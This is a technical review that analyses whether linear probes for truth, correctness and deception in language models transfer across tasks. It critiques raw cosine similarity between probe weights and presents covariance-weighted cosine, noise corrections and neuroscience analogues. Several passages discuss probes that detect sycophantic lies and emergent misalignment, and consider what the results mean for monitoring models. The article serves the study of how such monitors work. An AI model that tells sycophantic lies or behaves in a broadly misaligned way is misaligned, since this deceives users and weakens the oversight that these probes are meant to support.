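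Researchers also apply this reasoning to states other than truth and correctness. *Geometric Structure of Emergent Misalignment*, a draft study, compares steering vectors from six models that misbehave broadly after training on a narrow harmful task. It reports an angle of 100.2° between clusters of vectors (a cosine of about −0.18) and concludes that misalignment has several independent directions rather than a shared core.

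### Seven tasks in three models

Azizian and colleagues trained correctness probes on seven datasets. Natural Questions and SimpleQA contain general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD come with passages, and BioASQ covers biology. SVAMP contains simple arithmetic problems and GSM8K harder word problems. Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 Mini answered the questions, and a language-model judge then compared each answer with a reference.

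The researchers used two layers (the last layer and a layer three quarters of the way through the model) and two token positions at the end of the answer. Their main results come from the last layer of Qwen at the token that ends the answer, and they report similar results for the other combinations.

Every probe was tested on every dataset, and the results were averaged over five runs. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but mostly failed to transfer between these three and the biology and mathematics datasets.

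The cosines followed a similar pattern. The TriviaQA and Natural Questions probes had a cosine above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. To relate weights to transfer, Azizian and colleagues calculated how far each transferred probe's AUROC fell below that of a probe trained on the target dataset, which allows for some targets being harder than others. Probes with more similar weights had smaller shortfalls, with a correlation of 0.59, so cosine accounts for 35% of the variation in transfer.

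Azizian and colleagues call the geometry of the weights "the cause for the performance drops", but a correlation cannot establish cause. For example, probes trained on two trivia datasets could have similar weights and transfer well because both detect unfamiliar names. The reported p-value of 0.000038 also overstates the evidence. It matches the result of a test that treats the 42 ordered pairs of datasets as independent points, but those points come from only seven probes, and each cosine appears twice, once for each direction of transfer.

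### What counts as nearly orthogonal

Azizian and colleagues describe probes with a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60°, and unrelated directions in a space this large are much closer to 90°.

The cosine between a fixed unit vector and a random one with d entries has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The cosine behaves like a single entry of the random vector, and the squares of the d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. With Qwen's 3,584 entries, the standard deviation is about 0.017, and about 95% of random pairs have cosines between −0.033 and 0.033. A cosine of 0.1 is six standard deviations from zero, and 0.5 is about thirty.

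Two probes with a moderate cosine can also share a large component. Suppose each weight vector is the sum of a shared component and a separate one, and all three components are equally long and perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the two vectors is then 0.5. The separate components might be patterns specific to each task, or noise from a limited number of training examples. If they are noise, two probes trained on different samples of the same task would also have a cosine of 0.5.

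Random vectors are only a rough baseline, because activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can push the weights of unrelated probes towards or away from one another. Probes trained on shuffled labels would give a better lower reference point. Probes trained on separate halves of one dataset would give an upper one, since probes for different tasks should not be expected to be more similar than two probes for the same task. Without these references, a cosine of 0.3 could mean anything from a modest overlap to nearly the highest similarity the data allow.

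### Sparse probes and clusters of activations

Azizian and colleagues also compared which entries of the activation vector the probes use. They replaced the usual penalty on squared weights with one on absolute weights, λ Σⱼ|wⱼ|, which sets many weights to exactly zero. These sparse probes performed about as well as the ordinary ones. Their supports, the sets of entries with non-zero weights, overlapped by more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions but by less than 15% for most pairs. The researchers take the low overlap as further evidence of separate truth directions.

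Small overlaps are weak evidence, because the choice between entries that carry the same information can be almost arbitrary under this penalty. In the extreme case where two entries are always equal, probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give every input the same score, although their supports do not overlap and their cosine is 0. Real entries are rarely identical, but many are correlated. The overlap expected by chance depends on how sparse the probes are. If each of two probes used a random 15% of the entries, about 15% of the entries in one support would also appear in the other.

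Azizian and colleagues then plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, which is designed to keep similar points close together. Most tasks formed separate clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison. They see this as confirmation that truth is task-dependent.

Tasks can form distant clusters of activations and still share a truth direction. Adding the same vector to every activation in a task moves the whole cluster, but it changes all of a probe's scores on that task by the same amount, so the AUROC stays the same. The distance between clusters can therefore cause errors when a fixed threshold is used across tasks, but it does not change how the probe ranks answers within a task.

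### Rebuilding a probe from other tasks

If truth directions overlapped, it might be possible to assemble a probe for one task from the probes for the others. Azizian and colleagues tried this by combining the six other probes:

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

They chose the six coefficients and a constant using labelled examples from the target task. The combined probe still did worse than one trained on the same task without this constraint. They conclude that the target's truth direction lies outside the space spanned by the other six, and call this direct evidence of orthogonality.

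That conclusion is too strong. Six vectors span a tiny part of a space with 3,584 dimensions, and each contains noise and patterns from its own dataset. Six coefficients may be too few to cancel all of these, even if every probe also contains the same truth direction. Yoo and Skapars greatly improved transfer from role-play to insider trading when they used target labels to choose among 100 components of the activations, which gave them much more freedom than six coefficients would.

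Pooled training on the six other datasets also gave much lower AUROCs than training on the target. The researchers tried a more flexible classifier, with 16 small neural networks and a gating layer that learned which networks to use for each input. It only matched the linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when they tuned its settings on the target task. The limits of linear probes therefore do not explain the failure in these experiments. The result would also be expected if the six training tasks contained too little information to distinguish the general signal from patterns specific to those tasks.

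Probes trained on all seven datasets, including the target, came much closer, performing only slightly worse than the seven separate probes. Adding the weights of the separate probes worked about as well. Azizian and colleagues argue that overlapping probes would have interfered destructively when summed, so the sum's success confirms that the probes are approximately orthogonal.

Overlap between probes causes interference only if their weights conflict. Adding seven identical weight vectors gives a vector seven times as long, which ranks every answer in the same order as the original. The summed probe would work whether the individual probes were identical or perpendicular, so its success is not evidence for either.

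The summed probe gives a reason to doubt that low cosines imply poor performance. If the seven weight vectors were orthogonal and equally long, their sum would have a cosine of 1/√7, or 0.38, with each of them. The summed probe would then be nearly orthogonal to every task's probe by the researchers' standard, yet it performs almost as well as all of them.

A single direction can therefore separate right from wrong answers on all seven tasks. That direction could represent one general signal or a sum of seven task-specific ones, since a space with thousands of dimensions allows either. Azizian and colleagues found it only when they had labels from every task, which is a difficulty for monitoring.

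### The layer used for the comparison

Comparing probe weights at one layer can miss similarities at another. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. At some layers, a comparison between trivia and logic would therefore pair a well-formed direction with one that has barely emerged, and the low cosine similarity would reflect the different layers at which the two directions emerge.

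Changing the input can have a similar effect within a single task. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared truth vectors for statements with and without context, in four models and four datasets. The two vectors were roughly orthogonal in early layers but converged in the middle layers. A study of early layers alone would suggest that a model represents truth separately when context is present.

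Azizian and colleagues partly guard against this by using two layers, but both are late in the model. Their results don't show whether the probes would be more similar in the middle layers, where Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction that transferred between subjects.

### Good transfer with a low cosine

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reports excellent transfer between two probes with quite different weights. Researchers at Google DeepMind tested Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA and on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. After the model answered, the researchers showed it the question and its answer again and asked whether the answer was correct. The model could reply only "Y" or "N".

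The probes predict the model's verdict on its own answer, which the study calls verification, rather than whether the answer is correct. On TriviaQA, the model endorsed 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so even a perfect verification probe would miss about two thirds of the errors. The probes read layer 30 at the line break after the answer, before the model has processed the request for a verdict.

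The researchers used only the 3,395 "neutral" examples from MNLI, because the model endorsed nearly all its answers on the rest. They also trained probes to predict whether a second attempt would be correct. The table gives AUROCs for both kinds of probe.

| What the probe predicts | Trained and tested on TriviaQA | Trained and tested on MNLI | TriviaQA to MNLI | MNLI to TriviaQA | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
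| Verdict, all answers | 0.986 | 0.868 | 0.587 | 0.934 | 0.132 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 0.958 | 0.813 | 0.573 | 0.897 | 0.143 |
| Second answer correct, all cases | 0.891 | 0.697 | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.051 |
| Second answer correct, first answer wrong | 0.752 | 0.811 | 0.627 | 0.719 | 0.069 |
| Second answer correct, answer changed | 0.617 | 0.857 | 0.602 | 0.474 | 0.023 |
| Second answer correct, first answer wrong and changed | 0.621 | 0.862 | 0.547 | 0.477 | 0.027 |

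For the verdict on all answers, the MNLI probe achieves 89% of the above-chance performance of TriviaQA's own probe when tested on TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA probe achieves 24% of the MNLI probe's when tested on MNLI. Both transfers involve the same two weight vectors, whose cosine is 0.132, so cosine cannot explain the difference. A covariance-weighted cosine can differ between the two directions because it depends on the target task.

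Gemma's activations have 5,376 entries, so random cosines have a standard deviation of 0.014. The observed cosine of 0.132 is almost ten standard deviations above zero, although it would count as nearly orthogonal by the standard of Azizian and colleagues. In the study's empirical baseline, probes trained at the question's third token, which contains almost no information about the verdict, had cosines between −0.01 and 0.01 and did not transfer. The verdict probes therefore seem to share something, even though most of each weight vector is different.

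The researchers suggest that the MNLI probe found a general evaluation signal that is also present in TriviaQA, while the TriviaQA probe relied on features of its own task. One such feature may be the model's stated confidence, which predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 on MNLI. A probe trained on TriviaQA may therefore learn to rely on confidence, which is of little use on MNLI, so a probe trained on MNLI has to find another signal. The researchers did not test this explanation.

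Cosine similarity predicts some of the other results better. From MNLI to TriviaQA, labels with higher cosines generally transfer better, and the two with the lowest cosines do not transfer at all. There is no such pattern from TriviaQA to MNLI. The six labels also overlap heavily, since some are subsets of others, so they are not six independent tests.

The same study also compares two probes within TriviaQA. One predicts the verdict, and the other predicts how reliably the model knows the answer, measured as the share of 20 sampled answers that were correct. Their weight vectors have a cosine of 0.007, so the researchers conclude that the two signals are independent and that the verdict signal is not a proxy for question difficulty.

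This cosine is no larger than expected by chance, but perpendicular weights can still produce correlated scores if the activations vary together along the two directions. A regression gives better evidence, because it shows directly that the probe adds information, whatever the angle between the weights. The regression already included the measure of knowledge, the model's confidence, its verdict and the probability of its answer. Adding the probe's score raised the AUROC for predicting whether the model would change its answer from 0.919 to 0.958.

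### Correctness directions from a few examples

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used a simpler method on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one. They averaged these differences over about 50 questions to get a direction, then, for each new question, chose the answer that scored highest along it. They compared this method with choosing the answer with the highest average log-probability per token.

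Armstrong and colleagues computed directions for ARC-Challenge, high-school biology questions from MMLU, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most cosine similarities between these directions were below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. They concluded that models have separate directions for factual reasoning, subject knowledge and truthfulness.

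Their transfer results do not fit that account well. The table shows the percentage of biology questions that three of the models answered correctly with each method.

| Model | Answer likelihood | Direction from ARC | Direction from biology | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 40.3 | 60.7 | 40.3 | within ±0.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.0 | 60.7 | 48.7 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7 | 42.7 | 35.0 | within ±0.16 |

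In Qwen, the ARC direction improves on answer likelihood by about 20 percentage points, despite its low cosine similarity with the biology direction. The biology direction gives no improvement, so differing from it is an advantage here.

The likely reason is a lack of data. MMLU has only 10 to 30 validation examples per subject, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this adds noise. Noise lowers cosines as well as accuracy. Suppose ARC and biology have the same true direction, and an average over 50 examples contains noise as long as that direction. An average over 10 examples would then contain noise √5, or about 2.2, times as long. The expected cosine between the two estimates would be about 0.29, even though the true directions are identical.

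Transfer to TruthfulQA was weaker. The ARC direction scored 5 to 13 points higher than answer likelihood in the three smaller models, while a direction from TruthfulQA itself scored 38 to 45 points higher. Both datasets had enough examples to use the full 50, so this is better evidence of a real difference between tasks.

On HellaSwag, the ARC direction scored 11 to 27 points lower than likelihood. Armstrong and colleagues interpret this gap as evidence of a separate or even opposing direction for common-sense coherence. But likelihood is especially strong on HellaSwag, so the gap does not establish this.

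Armstrong and colleagues also found that the separation varied between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, no cosine exceeded 0.10. In Gemma 2 2B, the ARC and TruthfulQA directions had a cosine of 0.30, and the ARC direction gained 13 points on TruthfulQA. The gain was only 9 points in Llama 3.2 1B and 5 in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, where the two directions were nearly perpendicular. This pattern is consistent with cosine predicting transfer, but three models are too few to test it.

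The 20-point gain on biology may also be partly due to a weak baseline. Likelihood was the only output-based method in that comparison, and another, such as asking the model to pick an option by letter, might have done better. The gain shows that the ARC direction works on biology questions, but not that a developer would benefit from using it.

### Cosine and transfer between prompt templates

A high cosine can be as poor a guide to transfer as a low one. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this with function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Each is a kind of mean-difference vector, calculated as the average activation on prompts with worked examples of a task minus the average on prompts without examples. Transfer here means successful steering, not successful classification.

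The study covers 12 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, capitals or plurals, and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each task has eight prompt templates, for example "The opposite of {X} is" and "antonym({X}) =". Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, which gives 56 ordered pairs per task and 4,032 across all tasks and models.

The correlation between cosine similarity and steering accuracy on the new template ranged from −0.20 to 0.13, depending on the model. Each task's average accuracy explained 40% to 58% of the variation, and adding cosine similarity explained at most another 1.1 percentage points. A vector's accuracy on its own template was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. An earlier study of three tasks found a correlation of −0.57 between cosine similarity and transfer, but two of those tasks hardly worked,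 and the relationship disappeared with 12 tasks.

Nadaf also counted cases in which two vectors had a cosine above 0.80 but steering accuracy was below 40%. Each model had thousands of these cases, partly because the count includes the same pair of templates at several layers. Many may not be failures of transfer. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, vectors for the typical colours of objects averaged 35.7% accuracy on their own templates and 36.5% on others, so their average was below the 40% threshold even before any transfer.

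The test also covers a narrow range, because all the templates for a task are versions of the same request. For most tasks, a probe trained on one template loses little accuracy on another, which leaves little loss for cosine similarity to predict. The results therefore do not show that cosine similarity would be equally uninformative between different tasks.

A correlation calculated over many tasks can be misleading. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, higher cosine similarity between probe weights went with slightly better transfer within tasks, with an average correlation of 0.14. The correlation over all tasks together was negative because easy and hard tasks were mixed.

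The correlation of 0.59 that Azizian and colleagues found could have a similar source. Probes trained on different trivia datasets have similar weights and transfer well to one another's tasks, while trivia and mathematics probes have dissimilar weights and transfer badly. This difference alone could produce a high correlation, even if cosine similarity did not predict transfer within either group of pairs. In that case, knowing whether both tasks were trivia would predict transfer as well as cosine similarity does.

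## The mathematics of weight similarity

Raw cosine similarity does not reliably predict transfer because a probe's weights depend both on the difference the probe detects and on everything else that varies in the training task's activations. Two tasks can therefore represent correctness identically and still produce probes with different weights. Probes with very different weights can also give almost the same scores.

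### How noise changes the best weights

The signal is the mean-difference vector, δ = μ₊ − μ₋. The noise is all the variation among examples with the same label, such as differences in topic, wording and length. The within-class covariance matrix Σ describes it. For simplicity, we assume Σ is the same in both classes.

A probe with weights w gives the two classes average scores that are w·δ apart, and its scores within each class have a variance of wᵀΣw. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio is the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation within a class:

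s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw)

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution, the AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The linear probe with the largest s therefore has the highest AUROC.

Doubling w doubles both the gap and the standard deviation, so only the direction of w matters. It is simplest to fix the variance wᵀΣw at 1 and look for the weights that give the widest gap. At the maximum, no small change in w that keeps the variance at 1 can widen the gap. This requires the gradient of the gap, which is δ, to be proportional to the gradient of the variance, which is 2Σw. Solving for w gives

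w = Σ⁻¹δ

up to a constant factor. This is the formula for linear discriminant analysis. Its signal-to-noise ratio is z = √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ), the largest that any linear probe can reach on the task.

Suppose activations have two entries. On average, the first entry is 1 higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the second is the same for both, so δ = (1, 0). Both entries have a noise variance of 1. If the noise in the two entries is independent, Σ is the identity matrix and the best weights are (1, 0).

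If the noise in the two entries has a correlation of 0.9, the best weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). The second entry contains no information about correctness, but it varies with the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second entry cancels most of that noise and raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.95. The cosine between (1, 0) and (1, −0.9) is 1/√1.81, or 0.74, although the signal is identical in the two tasks.

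A third task might have the same signal but a noise correlation of −0.9. Its best weights are proportional to (1, 0.9), which have a cosine similarity of 0.10 with (1, −0.9). The table gives the AUROC of each probe on each task.

| Probe weights | Independent noise | Noise correlation 0.9 | Noise correlation −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| (1, −0.9) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
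| (1, 0.9) | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.95 |

The probes with weights (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9) are nearly perpendicular and transfer badly to each other's tasks. Only the noise differs between the tasks, but a researcher who saw both results could easily conclude that the tasks represent correctness differently. The mean-difference vector is (1, 0) for all three tasks. It is far from the best choice when the noise is correlated, but it works equally well on all three. This is a reason to prefer the plain mean difference in transfer tests, as Marks and Tegmark do.

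### Weights and activation patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings and use the weights to infer which parts of the brain carry a signal. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) distinguish a classifier's weights, which they call an extraction filter, from an activation pattern. The filter combines the measurements to recover a signal, while the pattern gives the strength and sign with which that signal appears in each measurement.

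In their simplest example, one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The weights are equal in magnitude, even though the second channel contains no brain signal. A surgeon who used large weights to locate a brain function could therefore cut in the wrong place.

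In another example, the channel without the signal gets the larger weight. The class averages differ by 3 on the first channel and by 0 on the second. The noise variances are 1.02 and 0.15, with a covariance of −0.30, so the formula Σ⁻¹δ gives weights proportional to (1, 2). In simulated data, the correlation with the class label is 0.83 for the first channel alone, 0.04 for the second alone, and 0.92 for the weighted combination.

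Haufe and colleagues prove that a simple formula converts weights into a pattern. For a single probe, the pattern is

a = Σ_tot w / Var(w·h)

where Σ_tot is the covariance matrix of all the activations, with both classes together. Each entry of Σ_tot w is the covariance between one entry of the activations and the probe's score. When the classes are equally common, Σ_tot = Σ + ¼δδᵀ, because the difference between the class averages adds to the variation within them. For the best weights, this gives

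Σ_tot Σ⁻¹δ = δ + ¼δ(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) = (1 + z²/4)δ

The pattern of the best probe therefore points along the mean difference. The three tasks in the table have different weights but the same pattern, (1, 0). To test whether tasks share a signal, researchers should compare patterns or mean-difference vectors rather than weights. Weights point in the same direction as the pattern if the entries of the activations are uncorrelated and equally variable, which is not true in language models.

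A pattern still includes anything that correlates with the label. If correct answers are longer in two datasets, both mean differences will include length and may look similar for that reason alone. Similar patterns do not guarantee transfer either. In the table, probes for tasks with identical patterns reach an AUROC of only 0.65 on each other's tasks, because the weights that cancel noise in one task add noise in the other.

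### Opposite weights with similar scores

For monitoring, a probe's scores matter more than its weights. Two probes with nearly opposite weights can score examples almost identically if the weights differ mainly on activation entries that hardly vary. The table shows one such case and one of the reverse, each with two uncorrelated entries.

| Weights of the two probes | Raw cosine | Variances of the two entries | Correlation between scores |
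|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) and (1, −10) | −0.98 | 100 and 0.01 | 0.98 |
| (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) | 0.98 | 0.01 and 100 | −0.98 |

In the top row, the second entry has much larger weights, so it dominates the raw cosine, which is (1 − 100)/101 = −0.98. But that entry barely varies. The covariance between the probes' scores is 1 × 1 × 100 + 10 × (−10) × 0.01 = 99, and each probe's scores have a variance of 101. The correlation is therefore 99/101, or 0.98.

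In the bottom row, the probes have similar weights on an entry that hardly changes and different weights on one that varies widely. Their weights look almost identical overall, but an example that scores high on one probe usually scores low on the other.

Real activations also vary much more along some directions than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimate that their data from Llama-3.3-70B have fewer than 100 effective dimensions, although each activation has 8,192 entries. Thousands of directions therefore contribute to the raw cosine but have little effect on any score. Training examples also constrain the weights poorly along these directions, so much of the directions' contribution to the cosine may be noise.

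### Covariance-weighted cosine

The covariance-weighted cosine counts each direction by how much the target task's activations vary along it:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣ_tot v / (√(uᵀΣ_tot u) √(vᵀΣ_tot v))

Here u and v are the weights of two probes, and Σ_tot is the covariance matrix of activations on the target task. If the activation entries all had the same variance and were uncorrelated, this expression would be the ordinary cosine of u and v.

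The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target data. The covariance between u·h and v·h is uᵀΣ_tot v, and their variances are uᵀΣ_tot u and vᵀΣ_tot v, so dividing the covariance by the product of the standard deviations gives the expression above. Researchers can therefore calculate it by running both probes on the same examples and correlating the scores, without constructing a covariance matrix.

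Unlike the raw cosine, the covariance-weighted cosine can have a different value for each direction of transfer. It also varies more between unrelated probes. With 100 effective dimensions, its standard deviation for random directions is roughly 0.1, compared with about 0.011 for the raw cosine in 8,192 dimensions, so a covariance-weighted cosine of 0.1 could easily arise by chance.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues applied the measure to probes for truth and deception in Llama-3.3-70B. They calculated each probe's similarity to one trained on the target dataset, then related that similarity to the first probe's AUROC on the target dataset. A linear fit of AUROC on the covariance-weighted cosine had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for raw cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, R² was at least 0.95 for the covariance-weighted cosine but as low as 0.01 for raw cosine.

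In June 2026, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte extended the test to 24 datasets and two more models. Ten of the datasets concern truth or lying, and six involve classifying gender, for example from biographies or tweets. The other eight are standard language benchmarks for tasks such as identifying the sentiment of a review or the topic of a news story. The researchers split each target dataset in half. They used one half to train the target probe and estimate the covariance, and the other to measure the transferred probe's AUROC. The table gives R² for each measure.

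| Setting | Covariance-weighted cosine | Raw cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and lying, Llama-3.3-70B, layer 33 | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Truth and lying, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Truth and lying, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Gender, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Language benchmarks, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |

Three other layers of Llama-3.3-70B gave similar results, and R² for the covariance-weighted cosine was above 0.93 in every setting. The correlations between entries are essential to this result. When the researchers used only each entry's variance, R² on the language benchmarks fell from 0.936 to 0.002.

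Researchers can also use the measure to compare versions of one model. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for sycophantic lies, which models tell to agree with a user, were more similar to truth probes in base models than in chat models trained to follow instructions. Transfer was also better in the base models. Truth probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

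### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte derive the relationship from the two quantities defined earlier. On the target task, the transferred probe has a signal-to-noise ratio of s, and the best possible probe has a ratio of z. Suppose the classes are equally common and the target probe has the best weights, w_t = Σ⁻¹δ. Scale the transferred probe so that its scores have a variance of 1 within the classes. The gap between its average scores is then s, and the three parts of the covariance-weighted cosine are

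wᵀΣ_tot w_t = s(1 + z²/4)

wᵀΣ_tot w = 1 + s²/4

w_tᵀΣ_tot w_t = z²(1 + z²/4)

Dividing the first expression by the square roots of the other two gives

cos_Σ(w, w_t) = (s/z) √((1 + z²/4) / (1 + s²/4))

As z grows, this approaches s/√(4 + s²), which does not depend on the task. Both this expression and the AUROC, Φ(s/√2), rise steeply around s = 0 and flatten as s grows. They flatten at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives almost a straight line. The table compares the exact AUROC with the line that has the theoretical slope at s = 0, 1/√π (about 0.564).

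| Signal-to-noise ratio s | Covariance-weighted cosine | AUROC | Straight line: 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Making the ratio negative flips the sign of the cosine and reflects the AUROC around 0.5. A probe with s = −1 has a cosine of −0.45 and an AUROC of 0.24, so the measure also identifies reversed probes. The relationship can't stay linear near a cosine of 1, because the line would give an AUROC of 1.06, above the maximum of 1.

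The formula for the cosine requires only class averages and covariances. The formula for AUROC also assumes that scores within each class are normally distributed. Most of these distributions were close to normal in the language-model data, and the relationship stayed nearly linear in simulations with clearly non-normal scores.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte identified four conditions under which the relationship does not hold. They tested the first two in the table on activations and the other two on simulated data.

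| Change | Effect | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Using the within-class covariance Σ in place of Σ_tot | The cosine becomes s/z, which does not flatten out as AUROC does | 0.83 |
| Using a mean-difference vector as the target probe | The target probe is no longer the best linear probe | 0.79 |
| Small separation between classes (z from 0.1 to 2) | Each task has a line with a different slope | 0.67 |
| Unequal classes (positive share from 50% down to 0.4%) | The line becomes steeper as positive cases become rarer | 0.84 |

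Separation is likely to be small on hard tasks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues obtained an accuracy of about 0.66 when they trained and tested correctness probes on GSM8K, which corresponds to z ≈ 0.8 if the threshold is well chosen and the classes are equal in size. At z = 2, a transferred probe with s = 1 has a cosine of 0.63 rather than 0.45, but its AUROC is still 0.76.

The cosine depends on class balance, which matters for monitoring because the cases of interest are usually rare. If a proportion p of examples is positive, p(1 − p) replaces the ¼ in the formula. For a probe with s = 2 and an AUROC of 0.92, the cosine with a near-perfect target probe is 0.71 when half the examples are positive, but 0.20 when 1% are. The probe ranks examples equally well in both cases, so a fixed cutoff for "similar weights" would not correspond to a consistent level of performance.

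### How much the law explains

A developer cannot use the law to predict transfer to a task without labels, because the calculation requires a probe trained on labelled examples from that task. A developer who has those examples could measure the transferred probe's AUROC on them directly.

The prediction is also close to a restatement of the result. The limiting formula, s/√(4 + s²), is the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels, coded as two numbers. When z is large, the target probe's scores are practically equivalent to the labels, so a transferred probe that agrees with the target probe also agrees with the labels. AUROC is another measure of this agreement.

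The target probes in the experiments fit their training labels more closely than their performance on new examples would suggest. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte report z values from 22 to 2,725, calculated on the half of the data used to train the target probes. A true separation of 22 would give an AUROC indistinguishable from 1, but they report only that AUROCs within each dataset exceeded 0.95, which corresponds to z ≈ 2.3.

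The large values are probably due to overfitting. Each training half had at most about 2,000 examples, while the activations had at least 3,584 entries, enough for a probe to separate the training classes perfectly. In that case, the covariance-weighted cosine measures roughly how well the transferred probe's scores match the labels on one half of the target data. This predicts AUROC on the other half with an R² of 0.98, which is unsurprising if the two halves are similar.

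The theory is more useful for explaining why raw cosine similarity fails. It shows which differences between weights can affect a probe's scores, and why those differences depend on the target data. It also provides a check that needs no labels. If two probes trained on other tasks have weakly correlated scores on unlabelled target examples, they cannot both be good detectors on those examples. Strongly correlated scores would not show that either probe is a good detector, because both could detect the same irrelevant feature.

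Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest that unsupervised methods might find a target direction without labels, which would make the measure predictive, but they leave this to future work.

Even a correct covariance-weighted cosine can't distinguish a difference in signal from a difference in noise. In the earlier example, the probes with weights (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9) have a covariance-weighted cosine of 0.35 on the task with a noise correlation of 0.9. The low value correctly indicates poor transfer, even though the signal is identical in the two tasks. A high value can also come from a shared confound, such as word association.

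### Correcting for estimation noise

A probe's weights are estimated from a limited sample, and sampling noise lowers the cosine between probes. Suppose the estimated weights for each task equal the true weights plus an independent random error. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this error is nearly perpendicular to the true weights and to the errors of other probes, so it makes the weight vector longer without adding much to its dot product with another probe's weight vector.

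Let r be the length of the true weight vector divided by the length of the estimated one. For tasks A and B,

observed cosine ≈ r_A × r_B × true cosine

Splitting a task's data in half makes it possible to estimate r. Two probes trained on separate halves of task A have the same true weights, so the cosine between them is about r_A × r_A. Call this split-half cosine c_A, and define c_B in the same way. Then

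true cosine ≈ observed cosine / √(c_A × c_B)

Suppose probes for two tasks have a cosine of 0.2, and the split-half cosines are 0.4 and 0.5. Even if the true directions were identical, the expected cosine between the probes would be only √(0.4 × 0.5), or about 0.45. The corrected value is the observed cosine divided by this maximum, 0.2/√0.20, which is also about 0.45. Without the correction, the two directions would look close to perpendicular. Psychologists use the same method, called correction for attenuation, to estimate the correlation between traits from imperfect tests.

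The probes compared between tasks must be trained on as many examples as the split-half probes. If they are trained on the full datasets, they will contain less noise than the split-half probes used for the correction, and the corrected value will be too high. The halves must also be independent. Many truth datasets contain pairs of nearly identical true and false statements, and splitting a pair between the halves would make the two probes' errors correlated.

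Small split-half cosines make the correction unstable. If both are 0.05, an observed cosine of 0.04 is corrected to 0.8, but an error of 0.02 in the observed value would change the corrected value by 0.4. Corrected values can even exceed 1. Repeating the random split many times reduces the error from the choice of split, but not the error from having too few examples.

The correction also does not remove patterns specific to a dataset. If correct answers in a dataset are usually short, probes from both halves will use length, so the correction treats length as part of the true weights. The penalty on large weights can also push the probes from both halves towards the same solution. The corrected cosine estimates how similar the weights would be without sampling noise, which can differ from the similarity of the underlying signals.

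The same correction applies to the covariance-weighted cosine if every comparison uses the target task's covariance matrix. The approximation is rougher because independent errors are further from perpendicular when there are only about 100 effective dimensions.

### Tests of shared coding from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have tests for whether a brain area represents a variable the same way in different situations. For *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. A hidden context, which switched without warning, determined which pictures called for a release and which brought a reward. There were two contexts, and so eight combinations of picture and context.

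An ordinary decoder for context is trained on some trials from every condition and tested on other trials from the same conditions. Its success does not show that context has a common representation across conditions. If each condition produced an unrelated random pattern of activity, a linear classifier reading enough neurons could still separate any four conditions from the other four.

Cross-condition generalisation is a stricter test. The researchers trained the decoder on only some conditions from each context, such as those with a reward, and tested it on the rest. They averaged the results over every choice of training conditions. If the conditions had unrelated random patterns, the decoder would perform at chance on the untrained conditions, however well it separated the training ones.

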